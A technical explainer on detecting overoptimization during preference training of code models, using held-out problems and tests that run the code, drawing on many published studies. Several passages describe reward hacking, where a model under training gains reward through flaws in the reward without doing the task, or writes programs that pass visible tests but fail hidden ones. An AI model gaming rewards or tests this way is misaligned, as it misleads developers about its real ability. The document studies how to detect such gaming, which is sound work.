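# When to stop preference optimization of code models, using held-out tests that run the code

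## Preference optimization of code models and the problem of going too far

Preference optimization trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rank higher. Developers apply it to code models (language models that write programs), usually after earlier training has taught them to code. It tends to make programs easier to read and closer to what the user wanted. But if training goes too far, the score it maximizes keeps rising while the programs stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

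Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. All the training described below adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

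### From demonstrations to a reward model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that follows instructions. RLHF has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in that project), and the model trains to predict those answers. For a code model, the examples are requests paired with good programs. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, which stays fixed so that developers can measure how far later training moves from it.

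Ouyang and colleagues next showed each labeler between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which gives a comparison for every pair. Comparisons between programs can be purely a matter of taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both programs solve the problem. In one pair, both programs compute Fibonacci numbers, but one has few comments and the other has a comment on almost every step. Three experts rated this pair 5, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the version with few comments) to 5 (strongly prefer the version with many).

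A reward model turns such verdicts into a score. It is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

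Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data.

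Reward models fit human preferences only roughly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Some of the misses surely reflect disagreement between people, as with the Fibonacci comments, but the next stage still maximizes a score that gets a good share of individual comparisons wrong.

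### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the third stage the model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers likelier. The two common algorithms differ in how they decide what counts as high. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The saving is considerable, since PPO keeps four models in memory at once, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out. For the question of when to stop, the choice matters less than what both have in common,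 which is the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

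The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

In words: draw answers from the trained model $P$, work out for each one how many times likelier it is under $P$ than under the reference model $Q$, take the logarithm, and average. Suppose a prompt allowed only two answers, a loop and a recursive function, and the reference model wrote each half the time. After training, the model writes the loop 90% of the time. With natural logarithms,

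$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If training had changed nothing, the result would be 0. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, practitioners often call it one. The divergence also grows quickly when the trained model often writes something the reference model rarely wrote. If the recursive version had started at 1% and training had raised it to 50%, the divergence would be 1.61. Nobody can sum over all possible programs, so developers sample programs from the trained model and average the difference in log-probability between the two models. According to Lambert, most RLHF set-ups as of 2026 use a KL penalty of this kind.

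How much $\beta$ matters is easiest to see from the exact solution of the objective, which has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model writes the loop and the recursive function 50% of the time each. If the reward model scores the loop one point higher, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of the loop rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the model writes it 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the model almost never writes the recursive function, even though the one-point difference may only be an error in the reward model.

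### DPO, the route without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

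$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred program relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling new programs. Lambert stresses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a reward is still implicit in the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model.

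The paper that introduced DPO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open how overoptimization would show up with this method. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where they trained models to summarize forum posts with DPO and two related methods. Runs with a weak pull towards the reference model did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

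### Proxy reward, gold signal and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. In RLHF it is the reward model's output, and in DPO it is the implicit reward. A gold signal is a more trusted measure of quality that developers keep out of training and use to judge the proxy.

The terms come from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to follow a whole training run would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies only. When they scored the language model's answers with both kinds of reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The pattern was regular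 enough for them to fit formulas to it.

Researchers define overoptimization differently. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues also count a plateau in the true reward. The wider definition is more useful to someone running the training, because training that doesn't improve quality still costs money and moves the model away from its starting point.

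Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples, so that its results on them improve while its results on new examples, *by the same measure*, get worse. In overoptimization, the model really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Lambert adds in *Lecture 9* that the proxy score improves on validation data as well. The standard precaution against overfitting, scoring the model on held-out prompts, will therefore miss overoptimization if the same reward model does the scoring. Detecting it requires a different measure as well as new prompts, because a program with a confident explanation, tidy comments and an off-by-one error can get a high score from the reward model on a new prompt as easily as on an old one.

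A model's predictions of held-out demonstrations can get worse while human ratings of its answers improve. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues found that their models overfitted by the first measure after one pass through the data. They trained for sixteen passes anyway, because the human ratings improved with more training.

### Why code is a favourable case

A gold signal is hard to get for a chatbot. Developers can ask more people, which is slow, or use another model of people's judgments, which may well share the first model's errors. For code, developers can run the program on a test's input and check the output. Quirks in the preference data, such as a bias toward long comments, can't change what a given function returns.

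*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized scoring code models by running their programs against tests. It introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Until then, most researchers had compared the text of a model's program with that of a reference solution. This comparison is unreliable because very different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that broken programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than working ones did.

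The basic measure is pass@1, the probability that one sampled program passes every test for its problem, averaged over problems. The estimate is the average of $c/n$ over the problems, where $n$ is the number of programs sampled for a problem and $c$ is the number that pass every test. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from their model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of only those three, pass@1 would be about 0.36, mostly from the easiest problem.

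Developers can therefore use the pass rate on problems held back from training as a gold signal for correctness. They can compute it easily at every checkpoint, without consulting the people or the model whose judgment they are optimizing. The pass rate measures only correctness, and its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

### Why developers still use preferences

Many developers train directly on test results, which makes sense if tests are more trustworthy than a reward model. A test-based reward system runs the program and rewards the model being trained when the program passes, without using a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Its developers avoided learned reward models on these tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking,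 in which the model being trained gains reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the task.

Tests don't measure every quality that matters in code, though. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) assigns readability and idiomatic style to rewards learned from human preferences, since passing a test shows neither. Of the five qualities listed in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), ordinary tests address correctness but not speed, memory use, readability together with maintainability, or security.

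Often there are no tests, so somebody has to write them. When language models write them, the tests are often brittle or wrong, as Paul and colleagues note. The program also has to run on its own, which rules out most real code because it depends on other files and libraries. Many requests to code models, such as explaining a function, suggesting a better name or reviewing a change, have no program output to check.

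Preference training does seem to improve qualities that tests don't measure. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) evaluated DPO and a similar method on four benchmarks of functional requirements and one of code quality, and found that qualities such as readability and style improved more consistently than functional performance. Still, one model, Llama3-8b, gained 42% in functional performance. Lambert's lecture also reports mixed results. The DPO stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, improved coding, while other preference training has raised chat scores but reduced coding ability. Developers can't tell in advance how a given run will affect coding ability, so they have to measure it.

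### Which checkpoint to keep, and when to stop

At the end of preference training, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 had to choose between checkpoints that did best on chat benchmarks graded by a language model and one that scored higher on mathematics, code and reasoning. They released the latter, according to Lambert.

A typical run might save ten checkpoints, with the proxy reward rising at every one. Pass@1 on held-out problems might climb from 0.42 to 0.47 by the fourth checkpoint, slip to 0.46 at the fifth and end at 0.40 (these numbers are invented). Looking back, the developer would keep the fourth or perhaps the fifth, depending on whether a one-point difference is real and how much the extra readability matters. But at the fifth checkpoint, the developer has seen only one small dip and must decide whether to pay for more training.

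## How the learned reward and the pass rate come apart in training

DeepSeek published a clear example of a reward rising while programs get worse. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, plots a run of about 700 training steps. The proxy reward, a helpfulness score, rises on an axis from 3.00 to 5.00, while pass@1 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, falls on an axis from 0.28 to 0.36. Given that range, pass@1 fell by at most about eight percentage points, which would be a little over a fifth of the problems the model used to solve.

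### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company used its chat model DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, to judge the answers behind this reward. The company ran the model four times on each pair of answers to the same question, shuffling which answer came first in case the order affected the result. It averaged the four results and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long across the whole dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to reward length. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus an output layer that produces a single score.

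These precautions address known biases in judging chat answers and are unrelated to code. The 66,000 pairs contain only non-reasoning questions, which rules out contest problems. The reward model also scores only the final summary that the user reads, not the long reasoning before it, where R1 does most of its problem solving.

### Lost skill or a wrong reward

DeepSeek presents the curve as an example of reward hacking. The curve alone doesn't establish that, because a falling pass rate has two possible causes.

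The reward model might misjudge code, for example by scoring a broken contest program with a fluent summary above a working one with a terse summary. Training would then make broken programs more likely. Or the reward model could judge chat sensibly, and training could still erode coding skill as a side effect. Each update changes parameters that the code model also uses for coding, and a helpfulness score includes no penalty when contest programs start to fail.

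The side effect seems more likely than a wrong reward, given what the reward model learned from. Another experiment in the same supplement shows that such a side effect can happen. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This reward is calculated by counting words, so it can't contain a learned error. With it, the model's reasoning stayed in one language and its mathematics scores held up, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, was slightly lower. Still, a wrong reward remains possible in the 700-step run. DeepSeek doesn't give the mix of prompts in its short account of that run, so the reward model may well have scored some coding answers, on which it had no relevant training.

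A developer could use data that the run already produces to find out why the reward and the pass rate diverge. At each checkpoint, the model writes programs for the Codeforces problems, and the tests show which ones pass. Scoring the same programs with the helpfulness reward model would show whether their reward rises as the pass rate falls. If it does, the reward is wrong about code. If the reward rises on chat prompts but stays flat on contest problems, the model is losing a skill that the reward doesn't cover. The developer could also pair passing and failing programs for the same problem and count how often the passing one scores higher. A result near 50% would mean that the score carries no information about correctness, and a result clearly below 50% would mean that training on it favours failures. Only people comparing early and late chat answers could decide whether those answers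 got worse.

The reason the reward and the pass rate diverge hardly matters for the decision to stop, but it affects which fix to use. If the reward is wrong about code, the developer needs to replace it on coding prompts, for example with tests. If the model is losing coding skill, the developer would mix in more coding problems or change the model less during training.

DeepSeek also shows only one curve and reports no repeated runs. Its main Codeforces evaluation uses problems from ten contests and samples 16 programs for each problem. If the curve uses the same problems, some of its fluctuation must be noise, although a trend over 700 steps is harder to explain that way. In response to the trend, DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage.

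Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make pass rates fall. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) includes a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open code model, with a test-based reward and no KL penalty. Pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, rose from 54.5% after 10 steps to 63.6% after 80 and 70.2% after 190. The contrast with DeepSeek's run is only rough, because this run is shorter and the model far smaller. The proxy and the gold signal are also nearly the same measurement here, since both come from running programs on tests.

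### Three reward models compared with tests

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that did score code. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. They used GRPO throughout and compared four rewards. One was based on tests, and the other three came from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model; AceCodeRM, a reward model for code; and their own reward model, CodeScaler.

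They evaluated the results on four benchmarks, sampling eight programs per problem, so the scores below are estimates of pass@1 in percent.

| Reward used in training | 8B, average of four benchmarks | 8B, Codeforces | 14B, average of four benchmarks | 14B, Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 5.4 | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Test-based | 37.0 | 16.4 | 39.1 | 20.8 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3 | 8.0 | 35.1 | 10.4 |
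| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 9.7 | 38.2 | 13.4 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 19.6 | 43.4 | 24.9 |

Training with each of the three reward models improved the programs. But on the 8B model, SkyworkRM produced only a little over a third of the improvement that tests did, and AceCodeRM about two-thirds. CodeScaler produced more improvement than tests, by 1.6 points on the 8B model and 4.2 points on the 14B model. A second run might plausibly reverse the 8B lead, but the 14B lead is harder to attribute to variation between runs.

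Which reward does better depends on the problems, and averages hide this. On the 14B model, AceCodeRM beat the test-based reward by 81.2 to 75.5 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The two tied on LiveCodeBench, and AceCodeRM trailed by more than seven points on Codeforces. A developer who had held out only easy problems would have concluded that the learned reward was better.

In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the same thing within a single run. They used their learned reward model, AceCodeRM, to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, which had not yet been through supervised fine-tuning. After only 80 steps, the pass rate on HumanEval rose from 61.6% to 83.5%, but it fell from 45.8% to 41.9% on BigCodeBench, where tasks call on many software libraries, and from 28.7% to 25.7% on LiveCodeBench. With a test-based reward, the pass rate rose to 48.6% on BigCodeBench and barely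 changed on LiveCodeBench. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The choice of a base model may also have contributed, because AceCodeRM learned from programs written by the fine-tuned version, and a base model writes differently. When they started from fine-tuned models instead, the learned reward and the test-based reward led to average pass rates within a point of each other.

### Collapse, decline and steady improvement

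Final scores don't show when a run went wrong. A larger experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They added 20,000 problems without tests, written by a language model, bringing the total to 44,000, and trained the 8B model again with each of the three reward models.

The SkyworkRM run collapsed, with answers becoming extremely long and the reward dropping rapidly. This failure differs from overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising, and a developer would have noticed it from the reward curve without running any programs. Zhu and colleagues report the best checkpoint before the collapse, which averaged 31.0, so the comparison is generous to SkyworkRM.

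AceCodeRM is the more worrying case because performance declined continuously during training rather than collapsing. The reported average is 32.4, above the starting model's 25.0, so there must have been an early gain before the decline. If AceCodeRM's own scores kept rising meanwhile, this is overoptimization in the full sense, and only a held-out check would have caught it. The extra problems didn't help either, since the average had been 33.2 with only the original 24,000.

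With CodeScaler the model improved steadily to 39.6, only one point more than it reached without the additional problems. So the main benefit was stability.

Testing the reward models beforehand apparently would not have predicted these results. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, SkyworkRM gets 81.5 and AceCodeRM 72.2. SkyworkRM is also slightly better at picking the best of eight finished programs, but AceCodeRM does better in reinforcement learning. A small version of CodeScaler, with 1.7 billion parameters, is the worst of all the reward models at picking from eight, yet training with it brought the 8B model to 35.4, higher than training with either SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM. A likely reason is that such benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones and reinforces whichever the reward model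 overrates, so a few kinds of answer that it badly misjudges matter more than its average accuracy.

### Why CodeScaler held up

Much of the difference comes from the training pairs. Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder with the test-based reward and saved the programs it generated during training. Because the model improved over time, these programs ranged from very poor to correct, and they resembled those the reward model would later score. The team labeled programs that passed every test as preferred and the rest as rejected. They also paired working programs with the wrong problems as negative examples, so that the reward model would not give good-looking code a high score regardless of the problem.

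AceCodeRM's labels are looser. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests per problem and threw out those that a stronger code model's solution failed. A program could count as preferred if it passed more than 80% of the remaining tests, so some of the preferred programs were wrong. Zhu and colleagues blame this kind of threshold for part of the gap, but their evidence is thin. When they rebuilt CodeScaler with a 70% threshold, the average fell only from 38.6 to 37.9. All of the net loss came from MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and the looser version did better on the harder sets, Codeforces and CodeContests. The quality of the tests seems to matter more than the threshold. In one comparison, the model scored 11.6 on Codeforces when trained with a version of CodeScaler that learned from problems with machine-written tests, and 16.0 with the version that learned from verified tests.

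One of the two safeguards used with the reward model is a syntax check. Code with a missing bracket gets no credit from tests because it doesn't run, but a reward model can still give it a high score if it looks plausible. CodeScaler therefore accepts only answers with a single block of code that parses, and treats all others as empty.

The other safeguard is reward shaping, which means transforming the score before training uses it. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, since only differences matter, so a valid program might score −3. If an unparseable answer simply received 0, it would beat that program. CodeScaler applies

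$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^{\,r}) & \text{if the code parses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the raw score. The transformed score is always positive. A raw score of −3 becomes 0.05 and a raw score of 3 becomes 3.05, so good programs keep nearly the same score and even a bad one beats an answer that doesn't parse.

Zhu and colleagues also ran SkyworkRM with both safeguards, which shows roughly how much each part contributed. The safeguards raised the 8B model's average from 29.3 to 32.0, and replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler while keeping them added another 6.6 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from a reward model that can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Given one of each, CodeScaler scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. This figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the programs come from the same kind of training run as its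 training pairs.

CodeScaler's reward model learned from test verdicts, not from people's preferences between programs, so its success is not evidence about reward models trained on human preferences. It is better seen as a substitute for a test suite that also works on problems without tests. Its proxy reward stayed close to the pass rate because its developers built it to predict passing, and a reward model for readability or helpful explanations is not built to do that.

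### An earlier result in favour of learned rewards

Two years earlier, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had success with a similar idea at DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*. They had around 40,000 code and mathematics prompts, with tests for every code prompt, and could have rewarded programs directly for passing. But they argued that some prompts had too few tests to catch every wrong program, which made the pass/fail results noisy, so they trained a reward model on those results and used its score instead. On two in-house sets of problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, the learned reward clearly did better than the raw pass/fail results.

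Training data partly explains why these results differ from SkyworkRM's collapse and DeepSeek-R1's falling curve. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's reward model and CodeScaler were both trained on the results of running programs, whereas R1's helpfulness model was trained on judgments of chat answers, and SkyworkRM is a general-purpose model. But training on test results does not guarantee a good reward model, since AceCodeRM was also trained that way and still performed worse than tests.

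The 2024 explanation, that a learned reward makes up for gaps in the tests, also fits the newer results less well than expected. If that were the main benefit, CodeScaler's lead over test-based rewards should be widest where the tests are weakest. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on KodCode and rStarCoder, two collections with machine-written tests. On the 14B model, CodeScaler led by 1.7 points on KodCode and 2.2 on rStarCoder, compared with 4.2 on DeepCoder, whose tests are verified. On the 8B model, the leads were 1.7, 0.6 and 1.6 points, respectively.

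They prefer another explanation, that a learned score is finer-grained than pass or fail. GRPO compares each program's reward with its group's average. With pass-or-fail rewards, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem when every program in the group fails. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of eight contains no success about two-thirds of the time. A learned score can still rank the eight failures and favour the ones that look closest to working. This is also a risk, because the ranking among failures depends entirely on the reward model.

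By the time of R1, DeepSeek had stopped using learned rewards on code, citing reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning and the resources needed to retrain the reward model. The scale may explain the change. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a run that long gives a model far more opportunity to find code that a reward model overrates. Nobody knows yet whether CodeScaler's rewards would stay reliable over a run of that length.

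### DPO on code

Published curves of pass@1 over the steps of a DPO run on code are hard to find. Studies of code usually report one pass rate at the end of training, and they tend to plot log-probability along the way. Rafailov and colleagues observed the early peak in summarization.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, followed 500 training examples through DPO runs on three small code models, measuring every 100 updates how likely the model was to write each program. The rejected programs became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred ones, though more slowly. The lost probability went to whatever was already the model's most likely output, which may not appear in the preference data.

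Yin and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the first answer's probability relative to the second's, so a model with probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8 minimizes it. If the first answer is the only program that works, pass@1 has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, while the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected programs has grown without limit. Supervised fine-tuning on the first answer would have pushed its probability towards 1.

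The reported pass rates fit this account, with some exceptions. They are pass@5 scores, the chance that at least one of five programs passes, on 500 held-out problems. The preference pairs ranked programs by the tests they passed, so the data favored correct programs. When applied directly to six models, DPO raised pass@5 for five of them and lowered it slightly for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, from 8.6% to 8.0%, a difference of three problems. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, the usual order, DPO lowered pass@5 for five models and left the sixth unchanged. Most of the drops were small. The largest was for Llama 3.2 1B, from 6.2% to 3.8%.

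Other studies found clear gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, scored generated programs and generated tests against each other, on the assumption that tests which many programs pass are more trustworthy, and built preference pairs from the scores. Their loss also included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred program, which counters the problem that Yin and colleagues describe. On DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, HumanEval rose from 31.5% to 42.1%. The nearest thing to a curve is a series of runs with different shares of the data:

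| Share of the preference data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 57.4 |
| 25% | 32.9 | 55.1 |
| 50% | 36.6 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 41.5 | 60.7 |
| 100% | 42.1 | 61.4 |

The gains flatten towards the end without turning into losses. But each row is a separate run, not a later point in the same run, so the table can't show what too many steps would do. One of the controls is more instructive. When Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs at random, so that the "preferred" program was no more likely to be correct, the model's HumanEval score fell by about a third, to 21.3%, and its MBPP score fell to 48.9%.

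The result also depends on which model wrote the training programs. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder got worse after DPO on programs written by another model, CodeQwen1.5. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, saw a milder effect with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B kept its LiveCodeBench score of 12.7% when trained on its own programs but dropped to 11.2% when trained on a Qwen model's, although its HumanEval score rose slightly. Their DPO runs on models' own programs lasted one pass through the data and changed most scores by about a point or less.

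A large amount of preference data doesn't seem to cause damage by itself. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) reports that after Ling-Coder-Lite was trained with DPO for two passes over 1.4 million pairs, it gave better answers to open-ended requests and its scores on standard benchmarks did not change substantially.

All these numbers describe the models that researchers chose to keep. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a code-completion model, saved a checkpoint every 100 DPO steps, roughly every six hours, and kept only the best. This is sensible, but if the pass rate fell at later checkpoints, the final scores would not show it.

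## Building a held-out check that can detect a decline

To detect a decline in pass@1, a developer has to measure it at every checkpoint, on the same held-out problems and under the same conditions. The result can still be misleading if the held-out problems leak into training, which raises the score for reasons unrelated to programming skill, or if random variation in the score is larger than the decline.

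### New problems and hidden tests

A developer can hold out whole problems, along with their tests, to check whether the model can still program in general. Another option is to hold out only some of the tests for the training problems, to check whether the model's programs merely fit the tests that scored them.

These two measurements can give different results for the same run. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small code model with GRPO on 250 problems from MBPP. One was rewarded using MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred extra, machine-generated tests per problem. The version with fewer tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, partly for wrong programs that the extra tests would have rejected. But when both versions were scored with the extra tests on 292 new problems, it was only 0.20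 points behind, well within the margin of error. The inflated reward alone would have wrongly suggested a loss of skill, while testing only on new problems would have missed the inflation.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses visible and hidden tests to evaluate coding agents (systems in which a language model writes, runs and revises code over many steps) on 30 large programming tasks. For a database, the visible tests check each type of query separately, and the hidden tests combine several types in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden pass rate of one, Claude Code, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible pass rate. The gap is meaningful because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, and a reference implementation passes both sets. Otherwise, the gap might only show that the hidden tests are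 stricter or wrong.

Even with fair tests, a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*. They had a language model read each program to distinguish bugs from cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that such a judge detected unambiguous reward hacking so well that hidden tests added little. So hidden tests are good for counting wrong programs, but reading the programs is better for finding out why they are wrong.

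New problems matter more than hidden tests for deciding when to stop, because users will bring problems that the model has not trained on. Hidden tests are worth adding when test results feed into training, whether as a direct reward or as labels for a reward model or DPO pairs. A reward like DeepSeek's helpfulness score involves no tests, so the model has none to fit.

### Keeping the problems out of training

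Contamination means that a model was trained on the held-out problems or their solutions. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because their model was trained on code from GitHub, where more than ten public repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so being handwritten no longer protects it from contamination.

A split by date is easier to renew. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained on the 880 LiveCodeBench problems published up to 4 January 2025 and tested on the 175 that the next release added. This keeps the test problems out of reinforcement learning, but the starting models may still have seen them, depending on when each model's earlier training data ended. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) applies a stricter rule, using Codeforces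 problems from March to June 2026 with a model whose training data ended in January. Only 41 problems qualified, and Codeforces publishes just the sample tests for them, so a developer who does this also has to write most of the tests.

Splitting by date doesn't catch old problems that reappear in new wording. For those, the developer can split by source, putting everything from one contest, website or code repository on the same side. Translations of a problem into other programming languages should also go on the same side.

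The most important check for contamination is to search the preference data for the held-out problems. If their solutions have leaked into that data, the model learns them during the run, which raises the pass rate just when overoptimization may be lowering it, and the two effects can cancel out. Contamination is less harmful if the reference model already knew some solutions, because every checkpoint then starts with the same advantage. The pass rates are too high, but comparing them across checkpoints is still informative. However, memorized problems may keep passing while the model's general skill declines.

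The held-out problems must also leave room for a decline, and a problem that the starting model never solves can't get worse. In one group of 20 held-out problems that Zhang examined, the starting model had a pass rate of zero on 17. When preparing training problems, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each problem and dropped the problems that no program solved, as either ambiguous or too hard. They also repeated the runs to find problems whose results changed. Both filters suit a held-out check as well, but some problems survive the first filter through a lucky pass, so the starting model will do slightly worse on them the next time even without training. The developer should therefore measure the starting pass rate again with fresh samples after filtering.

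Finally, the developer divides the problems into three sets: a training set for the model, a stopping set for choosing the checkpoint, and a final-report set that is used only after that choice. The third set is necessary because the checkpoint that scores best on the stopping set probably got that score partly by luck. Since the final-report set is used only once or twice, the developer can take many more samples per problem. Choosing the division before the first run, as Zhang did, removes the temptation to move awkward problems between sets later.

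### Running the programs under fixed conditions

Nobody knows in advance what a generated program will do, so it has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't damage the host machine or reach the network. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which emulates the host's resources so that programs never access the real ones, and added firewall rules to block outside connections. Each program should start in a fresh copy of the sandbox, because a file left behind by one program can change the result of the next.

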